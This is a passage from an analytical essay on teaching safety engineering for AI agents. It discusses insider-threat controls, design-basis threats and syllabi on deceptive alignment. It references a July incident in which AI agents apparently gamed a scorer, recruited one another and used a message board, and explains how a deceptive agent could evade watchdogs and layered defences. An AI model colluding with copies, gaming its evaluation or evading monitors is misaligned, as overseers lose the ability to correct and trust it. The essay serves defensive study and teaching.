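The chapter also explains well why safety engineers cannot leave attackers to somebody else. An intruder can create a hazard, for example by letting too much of a chemical into a reactor, and can disable the safety function that would shut off the flow. An intruder can also make a familiar hazard more frequent. If engineers expected the reactor to overheat once a year and an intruder makes it overheat every day, the equipment may wear out much sooner and their safety analysis no longer holds.

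Even so, the chapter's author thinks the clauses are too weak. IEC 61508 calls for analysis but no specific action, and IEC 61511 requires access control without advising who should have access. In 2015 Chatham House, a British research institute, reported security weaknesses at nuclear power plants, such as staff charging their phones from USB ports in control rooms. The author argues that the two standards' measures would not eliminate any of these weaknesses.

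Later documents pay more attention to security, but unevenly. CENELEC and IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020) gives guidance on applying IEC 61508 together with IEC 62443, the corresponding security standard. *Safety of machinery* (2023) focuses on intentional malicious actions against the safety controls of machines. It excludes physical manipulation, so it probably doesn't cover the operator who wedges a safety gate open. A specification from the OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, covers only functional safety and leaves malicious attacks to a separate analysis of the finished application.

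Researchers have also combined safety and security analysis. In *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević looked for methods that do this early in design. They narrowed 13,711 search results from 2012 to 2017 to 33 papers, a third of them from 2017. Besides STPA-Sec, they found a version of failure mode analysis that covers threats as well as component failures. This partly answers the complaint that failure mode analysis overlooks anything that hasn't broken, although the new version still examines only one cause at a time. They also warn that safety and security can conflict. For instance, encrypting a message takes time, so a message that protects somebody's life may arrive too late.

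### Insiders and the design-basis threat

Most of these clauses and methods deal with attackers in general. An AI agent working inside a company is closer to what security engineers call an insider threat, someone with legitimate access who could do harm. The basic precautions are at least twenty years old. In *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005) recommend least privilege, separation of duties, logging what employees do online, and extra caution with system administrators.

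Least privilege means people have only the access their work requires, so the repair agent would have no password for the payment records. Separation of duties means nobody can complete a sensitive action alone, so an agent that wrote a repair could not also approve it. A later guide, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, also recommends establishing a baseline of normal behaviour, which makes unusual activity easier to notice.

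Insiders may also understand the safeguards where they work. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2008) describes people who know the inner workings of security systems as a unique challenge in controlling nuclear material.

The nuclear industry also uses a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to resist, to decide how strong its defences must be. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has included such descriptions in its rules since 1979. Under the text in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, sites must plan for well-trained attackers who may use stealth or deception and may come through several entrances at once. A knowledgeable insider may also help them, either by disabling alarms or only by supplying information. The rule also lists an internal threat and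 a cyber attack.

A design-basis threat can help resolve a disagreement about where to start. Schneider tells engineers to decide on the threats first, because otherwise they may defend against the wrong adversary. Advocates of system safety advise starting with the losses and studying possible attackers later. A design-basis threat describes what attackers can do, so engineers can use it without predicting who the attackers will be. For the repair agent, it might specify that the agent can read the tests, work for twelve hours without supervision, and exchange messages with a thousand other agents. The company could then check its safeguards against those abilities without first deciding whether the agent has a lasting goal of its own.

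A design-basis threat also excludes some attacks. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, the regulator declined to make plants defend themselves against the deliberate crash of a large aircraft or against groups of 19 attackers. It explained that other federal organisations, including the military, deal with threats from the air. An AI company would have to set a similar limit, but might not be able to name anyone responsible for agents beyond it. The company would also have to reconsider the limit whenever it installed a more capable model.

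### How an AI agent differs from an employee

An employer's precautions against dishonest staff depend partly on facts about people that may not be true of AI agents.

| | Human insider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works slowly enough that a daily review of the logs may catch an attack in progress | Can take a great many steps between two reviews |
| Number | Usually acts alone or with a few others, and risks exposure by recruiting them | May run as hundreds of similar copies that share what they learn |
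| Deterrence | May fear dismissal, disgrace or prison | Has no career or liberty to lose |
| Inspection | Keeps their thoughts private | Leaves a complete record if the company keeps one, often with working notes |
| Testing | Faces each situation only once | Can face the same situation thousands of times, but may recognise a test |
| Correction | May respond to a warning, or lose their job | May change with retraining, which the developer can apply to every copy |

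Separation of duties is weaker when the agents doing the separate tasks are copies of one model. Banks require two signatures partly because two clerks who want to steal together have to trust each other, and the one who suggests it takes a risk. If one copy of a model writes a repair and another copy approves it, both decisions may rest on the same judgement. The July agents also recruited one another readily. A company would do better to give one of the tasks to a person or to a substantially different system.

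Deterrence may not work at all. The company can threaten to shut an agent down, but this will influence the agent only if it is trying to keep running, and an agent with that goal would be more worrying than one without it. A threat to the agent's score will have little effect if it already expects to be disqualified, as many of the July volunteers did.

However, AI developers have two advantages over an employer investigating a clerk. They can come close to reading the model's private reasoning and to replaying the same incident a thousand times with small changes. The ability to replay is easy to lose. The July investigators found that OpenAI had already withdrawn the main model. A developer that wants to learn from an incident should keep the model available for study under strict controls.

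### Why not build an agent that needs no guarding?

A deeper objection to borrowing from security engineering starts from the point in *ai safety mindset* that AI developers build the thing they are worried about. A bank can only try to keep burglars out, but a developer can shape its agent's goals. If this succeeds, the safeguards have no opponent to stop, and if it fails in a system much cleverer than its overseers, the safeguards may not hold anyway. On this view, a course that spends its time on access controls and logging teaches students to contain agents when they should be learning to shape agents' goals.

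This is a good argument for putting most of the effort into shaping goals, but safeguards are still worth including because many agents will fall between the two cases. The July agents were capable enough to do serious damage but left obvious traces. Ordinary precautions, such as isolating the agents from one another and responding quickly to alerts, could have limited what they did.

Developers also cannot reliably tell whether the shaping has worked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a training method gives 95 out of 100 models the right goals, and no test can identify the other five. The developer then has to put safeguards around all 100 to cover those five. Similarly, a bank that chooses its staff carefully still requires a second signature on large payments, even though this delays honest clerks.

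Dependability engineers would recognise this as a combination of fault prevention, which keeps faults from arising, and fault tolerance, which keeps a system working when some arise anyway. Avižienis and colleagues treat the two as complementary. Shaping an agent's goals is a form of prevention, so a developer who relied on it alone would be assuming that prevention never fails.

### What a course can borrow

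Least privilege and careful record-keeping apply directly to AI agents, since they limit or reveal what an agent does, whatever its reasons. The design-basis threat also carries over, as does Schneider's suggestion that engineers look for threats by asking who would profit from abusing a system. For an agent under test, the equivalent question is what would raise its score. In July, asking that question would have pointed engineers towards the scorer.

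Lessons on voting and separation of duties need to add the case where the participants are copies of one model. A teacher could work through the Byzantine generals problem with four generals as usual, then ask what happens if all four are the same person. Lessons on baselines of normal behaviour need adjusting too, because a company may have years to learn how an employee normally works but may replace a model within weeks.

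Security engineers have much less to teach about an opponent that changes when somebody corrects it, because a fix such as repairing a lock does not change the burglar. When a developer trains an agent not to repeat a break-in, the agent may learn to respect the limit it crossed, or only to avoid the particular act that the developer noticed. Students will need to learn how to tell these outcomes apart, and their teachers will have to draw on research on AI systems to teach this.

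## What do existing courses say about agents that deceive or seek power?

The critics' third claim is that existing courses built on safety engineering do not make up for what its methods leave out. Published syllabi are the easiest way to check this. The examples below come from degrees in safety engineering, from AI safety courses, and from a security course whose teacher has added a lecture on AI alignment. Each has a timetable, textbook or description online, so the sample is not random and favours institutions that publish their teaching material in English.

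In a syllabus, "adversarial" usually refers to people attacking an AI system. Anyone who counted sessions on these attacks as preparation for deceptive agents would overrate most of these courses.

### Attackers in safety-engineering degrees

The University of York offers an MSc in safety-critical systems engineering. Masters Compare lists ten modules, one on security and others on topics including hazard and risk assessment, safety cases, human factors and the safety of autonomous systems. York also sells the security module as a short course, with three days of teaching in May 2027. According to York's *Security for Safety-Critical Systems (SESA)*, students learn how security threats can develop into hazardous events and how to deal with them within the safety engineering process. A York reading list, apparently for this module, includes Anderson's *Security Engineering*. York students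 can therefore study intelligent opponents as part of the degree.

For 2021–22, the University of York withdrew its security module and made security one of two optional tracks in a module on advanced topics. The other track was robotics and autonomous systems. Students who took only one track missed the other subject, even though an autonomous system may behave like an attacker. Both subjects now have modules again, and Mastersportal's *Safety Critical Systems Engineering* lists the one on autonomous systems as "AI and Autonomous Systems Safety". It is unclear from the titles whether either module covers autonomous systems that work against their own safeguards. The topic would fit one of the learning outcomes in the University of York's *MSc Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, which is to use each analysis technique with regard to its strengths and limitations.

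MIT's undergraduate course *System Safety*, which uses two of Leveson's textbooks, comes closer to what the critics describe. In the 2016 timetable from MIT OpenCourseWare, sessions 3 to 16 cover hindsight bias, accident models, accident analysis, traditional hazard analysis, STPA, design for safety and human factors. Four of these sessions are on STPA, and none of the 14 has an intelligent opponent in its title. MIT's graduate version opens in much the same way, with the Bhopal disaster and accident models.

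But this timetable is ten years old, and nobody offered the course as preparation for AI agents. It shows what a safety engineer might have learned before such agents existed, and is much weaker evidence of what MIT teaches now.

### Does any AI safety course rely on safety engineering alone?

The sample includes no AI safety course that teaches little besides hazard analysis and accident models, which is the kind of course the criticism would apply to most strongly.

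The machine learning safety course from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation that Hendrycks directs, comes closest, but only the second of its eight weeks covers safety engineering. That week, students learn to break a risk into its components, compare accident models, and study black swans, which are rare, damaging events that most people fail to predict. The other weeks cover background, robustness, monitoring (two weeks), control, systemic safety and existential risk.

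In the second week, students must read either an essay arguing that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to an AI takeover, along with a shorter series on how AI systems change as they grow, or a paper on passages of text that fool reading-comprehension systems. Neither option has much to do with parts that break. An introduction to Leveson's accident model is optional. In the fifth week, students learn about Trojans, which are hidden functions that somebody planted in a model, and about detecting behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. That week's optional papers discuss why agents might seek power and whether they would let people switch them off.

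University courses on AI safety seem to contain even less safety engineering. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) examined the public pages of courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. It found that they typically explain how AI models work, introduce safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and then have students evaluate models. They don't typically include hazard analysis or accident models. Carnegie Mellon's 2025 course on trustworthy AI, for example, covers privacy, data poisoning, jailbreaking, and what happens when a model receives data unlike its training data. The intelligent opponents in data poisoning and jailbreaking are people rather than AI agents.

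This review is useful for seeing the general pattern but less reliable on any single course. For example, Tan and colleagues say in the text that every course outside Japan has at least some structured technical practice, but in their table they rate Princeton's practice as "limited".

They also describe a seven-week graduate course they taught at a Japanese university in 2024. It moves from the basics of machine learning to generative models and then to alignment, and has no part on safety engineering. Guest speakers discuss the safety of agents and corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. No session title mentions deception, but the fifth week covers inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model has adopted the goal its developers trained it to pursue. A lecturer could easily extend this topic to models that only pretend to have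 adopted the goal.

Several of these courses are more likely to produce students who have heard of misaligned AI but could not carry out a hazard analysis than the students the critics worry about, who know accident models but have never heard of misaligned AI.

### Two neighbouring chapters

Hendrycks's textbook is a better test because its chapter on single agents has about 16 pages on deception and power-seeking. Near the end of those pages, Hendrycks writes that misaligned power-seeking systems "would be adversarial in a way that most hazards are not". Such a system might use its power to resist correction, and as it became more capable, it could better anticipate what people would try next. This is essentially the critics' argument, even though Hendrycks treats AI safety as part of safety engineering.

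The chapter on safety engineering starts eleven pages later and makes little use of the point. Hendrycks defines a threat as "a hazard with malicious or adversarial intent". A power-seeking AI could fit that definition, but his examples are a hacker, a hostile nation, and somebody who contaminates training data. He also gives three reasons why accident models based on failing components do not work for complex systems: accidents can happen when nothing has failed, causes can form loops, and underlying conditions can matter more than particular events. His list omits a good fourth reason, that a component might search for gaps in the safeguards.

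The same thing happens with the risk equation, which multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity. Hendrycks applies it to an AI system capable of seizing critical infrastructure, and rightly says that engineers also need to know how likely the system is to try. But that likelihood may change when the engineers add a defence, the problem the National Research Council's committee found in the estimates for terrorists.

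His arithmetic for layers of defence has a similar weakness. Hendrycks suggests that an extra layer can often be expected to remove about 90% of the remaining risk. He gives three examples:

- fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests;
- an artificial conscience, which makes it less likely to harm people in pursuit of its objective;
- AI watchdogs, which monitor it for bad behaviour.

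If each layer stops nine harmful actions in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. That estimate is probably too optimistic for an agent with goals of its own. Training the agent to refuse harmful requests does nothing about harmful plans the agent comes up with on its own. The conscience is also part of the agent, so if training has given the agent the wrong goals, it may well have made the conscience faulty too. The watchdogs, the remaining layer, might still catch nine in ten ordinary misdeeds, but a deceptive agent would look for actions they miss.

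The chapter gives some advice that suits such agents. When Hendrycks recommends least privilege, he refers back to power-seeking AI. He says that research on transparency could help operators anticipate deceptive decisions. He also recommends red teams, groups who try to think of as many ways as possible to misuse or sabotage a system. A student could apply all of this to the software-repair agent. But the chapter has no worked example in which an agent meets several defences and responds to them.

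Hendrycks already tells a story that could be used to teach deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training because doing so will help it pursue a different goal later. To explain black swans, he describes a turkey whose keepers feed and shelter it until the day they take it to slaughter. All the turkey's evidence suggested that the keepers were kind, and Hendrycks uses the story to show that a theory can fit every past observation and still be wrong. But the keepers also treated the turkey well because this served their own purpose, as a deceptively aligned system would. More observations of the same kind would not have helped the turkey, which needed to consider what the keepers stood to gain.

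### What students have to do

Assignments show what students practise better than lecture titles do. In the Center for AI Safety's course, the written assignment for the safety-engineering week is on risk models, and later ones are on robustness and monitoring. Students also choose two of four coding assignments: deep learning, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and machine ethics. A student who chose the last two would write no code for resisting an attacker. None of the four is specifically about an agent that hides its intentions.

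The oil and gas engineer who praised the course's framework also criticised how little the course did with it. The lectures introduced STAMP, Leveson's accident model and the basis of STPA, but did not seem to apply it elsewhere. The reviewer could not tell which hazard the course was meant to address, and suggested that it should be a misaligned goal. The part on existential risk relied on quick recaps and the opinions of famous people, with few concrete accounts of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. The reviewer also asked how anyone would distinguish a model seeking power from one just doing its job, which an engineer analysing a real agent would need to know.

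Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied that the part on existential risk was unfinished. A later syllabus requires students to read an overview of catastrophic AI risks. Another commenter thought too much emphasis on such risks might put off students who only wanted the technical content, so some of the gaps may have been deliberate.

Woodside also defended using Trojans to teach deception. A Trojan makes a model behave normally except in one situation, much as a deceptive AI system might cooperate until it had a chance to turn on its overseers. The comparison is reasonable, and students can practise detecting Trojans without waiting for a deceptive model. But whoever plants a Trojan chooses its trigger, whereas a deceptive agent would decide for itself when to act and could change its plan if it noticed someone watching.

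The Japanese course gives students more choice in what they are assessed on. Attendance counts for 20% of the mark and a team presentation for 30%. Each team presents a concrete failure, such as a model that states falsehoods confidently, and outlines how to test for it and reduce it. The remaining 50% is for a research plan that identifies a risk, the people it affects, ways to evaluate it, and a way to mitigate it. A team could choose an agent that deceives its evaluators, but it could also get full marks without considering any agent that works against safeguards.

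At the end of the course, 19 of the 35 students answered an anonymous questionnaire. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues suggest that combining lectures with group analysis helped students learn to reason about failures. Students' ratings of their own learning are weak evidence for this, and nearly half the class did not answer. None of the five rating questions was about deception or intelligent opponents.

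### Is a deceptive agent a safety problem or a security problem?

Students on a security course have an advantage, because they have already practised thinking about opponents. Li's *AI Alignment, Safety & Secure-by-Design* gives the plan for week 15 of CSCI 5773, a university course on the security of emerging systems. Earlier in the course, students learn about data poisoning, prompt injection, weaknesses in AI agents, and inputs designed to mislead a model. The alignment lecture lasts nearly two and a half hours, but deceptive alignment probably gets only a few minutes, because it shares a 30-minute part with reward hacking, two other accounts of how alignment can fail or succeed, several training methods and an exercise.

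Li explains the idea clearly, but also tells students that security means protecting systems from adversaries, while safety, which includes alignment, means making systems behave correctly even when there are no adversaries. Students might reasonably conclude that they can stop thinking about opponents when they study alignment, although a deceptively aligned model is an opponent. Li does say that safety and security complement each other, and warns that attackers can poison the human feedback used to train a model, but in that example too the attacker is an outsider.

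In the ten-minute exercise, students identify what has gone wrong in three scenarios and propose a remedy. A platform recommends addictive content because its designers measure satisfaction by time spent. A cleaning robot that learned on wooden floors tries to remove the pattern from a carpet. An AI research assistant, rewarded for papers that pass peer review, learns to write plausible claims that reviewers cannot easily reject.

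None of the three is an example of deceptive alignment. Li classifies the research assistant's behaviour as reward hacking and proposes judging its papers by their long-term reproducibility and impact. But the assistant may also be deceiving the reviewers, if it earns its reward by giving them false beliefs. Students would have to think harder if asked what the assistant would do after it found out about the reproducibility checks.

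### How the courses compare

The proportions in the table are rough because a module, a week and a page are different units. "Opponents" includes human attackers except where the table specifies AI.

| Course or book | Main topics | Share on intelligent opponents | Work on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety engineering** | | | |
| York MSc | Hazard analysis, safety cases, human factors, autonomous systems | One of ten modules | Coursework, apparently, in the security module |
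| MIT *System Safety*, undergraduate (2016) | Accident models, hazard analysis, STPA, human factors | None of sessions 3 to 16, by title | None specified; three assignments, a project and an exam |
| **AI safety** | | | |
| Center for AI Safety course | Safety engineering, robustness, monitoring, control | Parts of at least four of eight weeks | Written work on robustness; optional coding on adversarial attacks |
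| Hendrycks's textbook | AI risks, single agents, safety engineering, ethics, governance | About 20 of nearly 500 pages on deception and power-seeking by AI | Quizzes and discussion questions online |
| Japanese course | Machine learning, generative models, alignment | No session by title; guest talks on related topics in two of seven weeks | Only if a team chooses the topic |
| **Security** | | | |
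| CSCI 5773 | Attacks on AI systems, then alignment | Most of the course on human attackers; a few minutes on deceptive AI | A short exercise without a case of deceptive alignment |

A syllabus lists what a course plans to cover, which may differ from what lecturers teach. A lecturer at York may spend an hour on deceptive agents in the module on autonomous systems, while a lecturer elsewhere may run out of time before reaching the slide on deception. Reading lists also go out of date, and students skip optional papers. Most importantly, a syllabus doesn't record whether students learned to anticipate an opponent.

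The critics' third claim is still too broad, because the AI safety courses with a safety-engineering part also teach about misaligned AI, and York's safety engineers can study attackers. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that students learn to analyse hazards in one week or chapter, hear about deceptive agents in another, and seldom have to combine the two. None of the published assignment descriptions requires students to use a fault tree or control-loop diagram to work out how an agent inside the system would try to get past the safeguards.

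## Is there evidence that students lack adversarial thinking, and can it be taught?

Students may be good at thinking about opponents even if their assignments don't require it. Researchers could test whether safety-engineering students are worse at it by showing the same system to people trained in safety, in security or in neither, and comparing what each group expects an opponent or an AI agent to do. None of the studies discussed below makes that comparison. Their participants are computing students and security professionals, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about the critics' conclusion.

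The closest evidence comes from Jalali (2017), *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, which compared experienced professionals with an inexperienced control group in a simulation game about building a company's cyber defences. Over 1,479 runs, the professionals understood the delays in building defences no better than the novices did, but they were better at learning to act proactively. However, the game tested how players coped with delays and unpredictable incidents, not whether they could work out what a particular opponent would try, and the study measured the effect of professional experience rather than of a course.

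### Finding moves and predicting them

Fred Schneider, who wrote the draft textbook on computer security, has pointed out that game theory specifies every player's possible actions in advance, whereas in cybersecurity and safety-critical systems a large part of the challenge is working out what those actions are. His remark, quoted in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking* (Young and Krishnamurthi, 2021), suggests that adversarial thinking has two parts: finding the moves an opponent could make and predicting which one it will choose. An engineer who could perfectly predict which of five known routes an agent would take might still have overlooked the July agents' message board.

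Young and Krishnamurthi's own study is mostly about finding moves. They studied an accelerated introductory computing course at Brown University in autumn 2020. The class had about 120 students, most of whom had programmed before but had little or no security education. Alongside their programming tasks, students read an article or watched a video and answered a question in up to three paragraphs. The researchers sampled 20 to 25 answers to each of seven questions and recorded whether the students had experimented with a system, speculated about how it worked inside, considered other people's aims or unintended uses, or referred to earlier assignments.

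In the eighth week, students had to find ways to abuse the course's online discussion forum, and 23 of the 24 sampled answers earned credit for considering aims or unintended uses. One student noticed that a yellow star marked staff names and that anybody could add a star emoji to their own surname. Another observed that the forum's designers seemed to assume only students would abuse it.

These beginners clearly had some ability, but the question had told them that there was abuse to find. The category also covers sympathy for users whom a system serves badly, which is not what the critics mean by adversarial thinking. Both researchers had helped run the course, one as its professor, and they acknowledge that this may have made them generous. In the sixth week, students had to explain how a popular system forces its users to live in "someone else's imagination". They could have tried out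 a system while pretending to be a different user, but the question didn't tell them to, and none of the 20 sampled answers earned credit for experimenting.

### When nobody says what to look for

The engineers responsible for an AI agent may not be told that there is anything to find. In *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) gave students a vaguer hint, telling them that players of a game would try to cheat, but not how. Fifteen computer science undergraduates each spent an hour on a video call improving the text-based adventure game while thinking aloud, without using language models. The game gives players who pause it a passcode that restores their progress later. Only two of the students had taken a security-related course, in cryptography.

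Thirteen of the 15 recognised some kind of threat. One found that the passcode was the name of the current level, typed in the name of a later level, and skipped to it. Another worked out almost immediately that a player on the third level could have at most four health upgrades, so a passcode showing six or eight was suspicious.

However, nine students did not describe the task as a matter of security or cheating, although they had just read aloud that players would cheat. Seven of them noticed threats anyway, but the other two designed their solutions as if nobody would attack. One of the two said there were "no crazy people" who would create a million saved games. That is a fair guess about human players, but a program could create that many.

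The students who did see the task as a security problem showed more signs of a security mindset on average. This fits the critics' worry that students can think about opponents but may not realise that a problem calls for it. The other side also has reason for caution. Jensen and colleagues think cryptography training probably narrowed the attacks and defences considered by the two students who had it, though two students are too few to establish that.

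The study is small, its participants were volunteers, and the researchers deliberately did not judge whether the defences worked. Three students relied on shift ciphers, which replace each character with another a fixed distance along and are easy to break. These students had considered only an opponent who would not try very hard.

### Can students learn to predict an opponent?

Most of the evidence on teaching prediction comes from Seth Hamman of Cedarville University and teachers who use his material. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) argue that the usual aim of getting students to "think like a hacker" is too vague to yield proper learning outcomes. In a lecture with the same title, Hamman (2022) divides the skill into hackers' technological capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning, and says that teachers are most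 likely to overlook strategic reasoning. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* also calls this a blind spot in security education. If so, safety engineers who borrow a standard security course may not get much help with strategy.

*Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues, 2017) reports that students tested before and after two hours of basic game theory became significantly better at anticipating other people's strategic actions. Hamman's 2016 dissertation, *Improving the Cybersecurity of Cyber-Physical Systems Through Behavioral Game Theory*, reports a classroom experiment with the same result. This is probably the same experiment, so it should not count as separate evidence.

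In *Adversarial Thinking*, Katz describes teaching a longer version to 21 network-security students at Georgia Southern University in 2019. The module took five class sessions, or just over six hours. In one lesson, students analysed a naval battle from the Second World War. A Japanese fleet could sail north or south of an island, and the Allied general Kenney could send his reconnaissance either way. The table shows how many days of bombing the fleet would suffer in each case.

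| | Fleet sails north | Fleet sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Kenney searches north | 2 | 2 |
| Kenney searches south | 1 | 3 |

The fleet never does worse by sailing north, so Kenney should expect it there and search north, even though he could get three days by searching south. Students learn to look at the choice from the opponent's side before their own.

To measure progress, Katz gave the students the same exercise before and after the module. In the exercise, a company fears that an insider will steal customer data from an old mainframe. The data builds up from Monday to Friday, and the company clears it every weekend. Each student divides 100 hours of log inspection among the five days, and every hour adds one percentage point to the chance of catching a theft on that day. The company gains 10 points if it catches the insider, and loses 1 point if it misses a theft on Monday, 2 on Tuesday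 and so on up to 5 on Friday.

Another 33 computing students had already played the insider. Of these, 36% attacked on Tuesday, 46% on Wednesday and 18% on Thursday. Nobody chose Friday, when there was most to steal, presumably because they expected the company to be watching. If *a* is the share of insiders who attack on a given day, *d* the chance of catching them and *v* the cost of missing them, a defender's score is the sum over the five days of

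*a* × [10*d* − (1 − *d*)*v*].

Katz converts this to a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 19 students whose scores he compared, 16 improved, and the average gain was statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.001). This is encouraging, but he describes no comparison group that repeated the exercise without the module, so some students may have done better because they had already thought about the problem once.

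### What the audit exercise rewards

A less obvious problem with the scoring formula is that it gives a perfect score to a schedule that an insider could evade. The best possible answer is to spend all 100 hours on Wednesday. The company then catches the 46% of insiders who attack that day, for 4.6 points, and loses 0.72 points each on Tuesday and Thursday. The total of 3.16 converts to a score of 100. But an insider who found out about this schedule would wait until Friday and steal the whole week's data with no risk of detection.

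The table applies Katz's formula to four schedules. It also shows how much the company would lose on average to an insider who knew the schedule and chose the best day.

| Hours from Monday to Friday | Score out of 100 | Average loss to an informed insider |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 100 | 5 points |
| 0, 36, 46, 18, 0 | 80 | 5 points |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 43 | 2 points |
| 7, 14, 21, 27, 31 | 42 | about 0.35 points |

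The last schedule is close to the best protection against an informed insider, yet it gets the lowest score of the four. If insiders cannot see the schedule and behave like those 33 students, a high score indicates good judgement. But a student could also get a high score by learning one group's habits and treating them as fixed, which is what the National Research Council committee criticised in the bioterrorism assessment. A test of readiness for AI agents would have to let the opponent respond to the student's answer.

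*Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* describes assignments in which students write a reference monitor, a program that checks whether other code's actions are allowed. They then write code to get past each other's monitors. Teachers have used the assignments in about a dozen classes. According to survey results, 76% of the students who had not understood reference monitors and access control did understand them after a module of two to three weeks. That figure measures understanding of the concepts, not skill at anticipating an attack.

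### Turning a skill into a habit

Other teachers have tried to get students to notice security problems without being prompted. In a homework assignment at the University of Washington, students review a current event and a new technology. For the technology, they assess possible security and privacy problems, their severity, and ways to address them. The teachers compare this to learning French by moving to France, and hope that students will start thinking about security even while walking the dog. Roesner and Kohno's *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules* describes a version that uses science fiction.

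This is a sensible response to the problem that Jensen and colleagues found, because a student with the habit would not need a hint. Finding out whether the homework creates that habit would require testing students without hints some time after the course.

Some professionals clearly think adversarially. For *The security mindset: characteristics, development, and consequences* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having a security mindset. From the interviews, they identified three aspects of this mindset: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating how much the flaws matter in a larger context. These aspects develop in different ways, so a single exercise may not train all of them.

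The distinction helps explain OpenAI's slow response to the warning of 27 June, when monitoring and investigation worked but evaluation did not. A course that taught students only to spot anomalies would not have prepared them for evaluation, the last step.

The interviews cannot show whether the participants learned the mindset or chose security work because they already had it. Participants also mentioned mental health pressures, tension at work and harm to personal relationships. Teachers who want students to suspect everything should probably take these problems seriously.

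### What curriculum guidelines ask for

Guidelines for computing education do mention adversarial thinking. Young and Krishnamurthi report that *Cybersecurity Curricula 2017*, from the computing society ACM and related organisations, defines it as considering "the potential actions of the opposing force working against the desired result". They prefer this to definitions based on hackers, but find "opposing" too strong. They think it is enough to consider outcomes very different from those the system's builder intended. Their broader wording suits AI agents better, because an agent can rewrite its tests without opposing anybody.

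The US National Security Agency designates colleges as centres of academic excellence in cybersecurity. Katz says one requirement of the programme is that students identify the "bad actors in cyberspace" and compare their resources, techniques, motivations and aversion to risk. A student could meet this requirement with a good table of criminals and foreign governments, without predicting what either would do. The table would probably not include an AI agent working inside a company.

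A guideline also has little effect on students who never take the relevant course. General guidelines for computer science degrees have included security since 2013, but Jensen and colleagues write that many students still graduate without meaningful exposure to it because courses are scarce, optional or have demanding prerequisites. The accreditation body ABET expects computing students to understand security issues, but Young and Krishnamurthi note that its criteria don't specify how to achieve this. All these documents concern computing or cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence of what a safety engineer will have learned.

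### From human attackers to AI agents

None of these studies uses an AI agent as the opponent, but there are reasons to expect some of the skill to transfer. The student who thought of forging a staff star looked for a feature that the forum's designers had trusted too much, and an engineer searching in the same way would find tests that the repair agent can edit. Working out that a fleet will sail north requires knowing only its options and what it gains from each, and an engineer can consider the same things about an agent.

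But practising on human attackers may also teach students things about humans that mislead them about AI agents. Katz's module lists money, showing off and the excitement of a challenge as hackers' motives. None of these would suggest that an agent might attack another company to learn how its test is scored. Jensen and colleagues raise the similar possibility that students consider only threats with malicious or financial motives.

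Students have difficulty transferring what they learn even within one course. In Young and Krishnamurthi's samples, only 6 of 163 answers referred to material from earlier assignments. This count probably underestimates what students carried over, because they were told to be brief and an earlier reading can influence an answer that doesn't mention it. Still, Young and Krishnamurthi warn against assuming that students will automatically apply lessons from a security course in other contexts.

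The studies therefore provide little evidence that students cannot think about opponents. They provide more evidence that students do it unevenly and depend on prompting, and some evidence that a few hours of teaching can improve one part of the skill in the short term. They don't show whether safety-engineering courses make students better or worse at it.

### An experiment that a university could run

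A university could test the critics' conclusion directly, at modest cost, by randomly assigning safety-engineering students to two versions of a module with the same teacher, hours and introduction to STPA. One group would spend the remaining time studying more accidents. The other would study cases in which an agent looks for ways past the safeguards and responds when somebody closes one.

Afterwards, every student would get an hour to analyse a system that neither group had studied, such as an AI agent that schedules operations in a hospital. The description would contain six accidental hazards and six strategic ones. An accidental hazard might be that two hospital computers show different times, so a cancelled operation stays on the list. A strategic one might be that the hospital scores the agent on waiting times, which the hospital calculates from records the agent can edit. A pilot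 test would help to make the two kinds about equally hard to find.

The instructions should ask for "hazards" without mentioning attackers or deception, since the critics worry that students will not think of these unprompted. Two graders who do not know which version a student took would compare the answers with the list. They would also count implausible hazards, because a student who lists every hazard they can imagine will include the real ones by chance. Students who have not yet taken the module could take the same test, which would show whether ordinary safety teaching improves or weakens the ability to see strategic hazards.

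The university should also check that the second group does not miss more accidental hazards than the first, which takes more students than the main comparison. Suppose scores on each set of six hazards have a standard deviation of 1.5. The experiment then needs about 36 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of one strategic hazard at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 112 in each for the same chance of ruling out an average loss of half an accidental hazard, if there is really no loss. With only 36 in each, the results would be compatible with a loss of 0.7 even if the two groups had identical averages. A class the size of Brown's could provide enough students for the first test in one term, but several universities would have to pool their results for the second.

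The students could then propose safeguards, and the teacher could give each student a second page describing how the agent responds to them. Students who had learned only a list of tricks would probably do well on the first page and badly on the second. If students from both versions found most of the strategic hazards and coped with the agent's response, the critics would be wrong about what safety-engineering students lack. If both groups did badly, the critics could still be right about the gap, but the new material would not have closed it.

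## What would each side put into a course?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like that, so teachers have to divide their course hours without that evidence. A teacher who adds a lecture on deceptive agents must drop something else or ask students for more time. What to drop depends largely on where the teacher expects harm to come from.

### Keep hazard analysis and organisations at the centre

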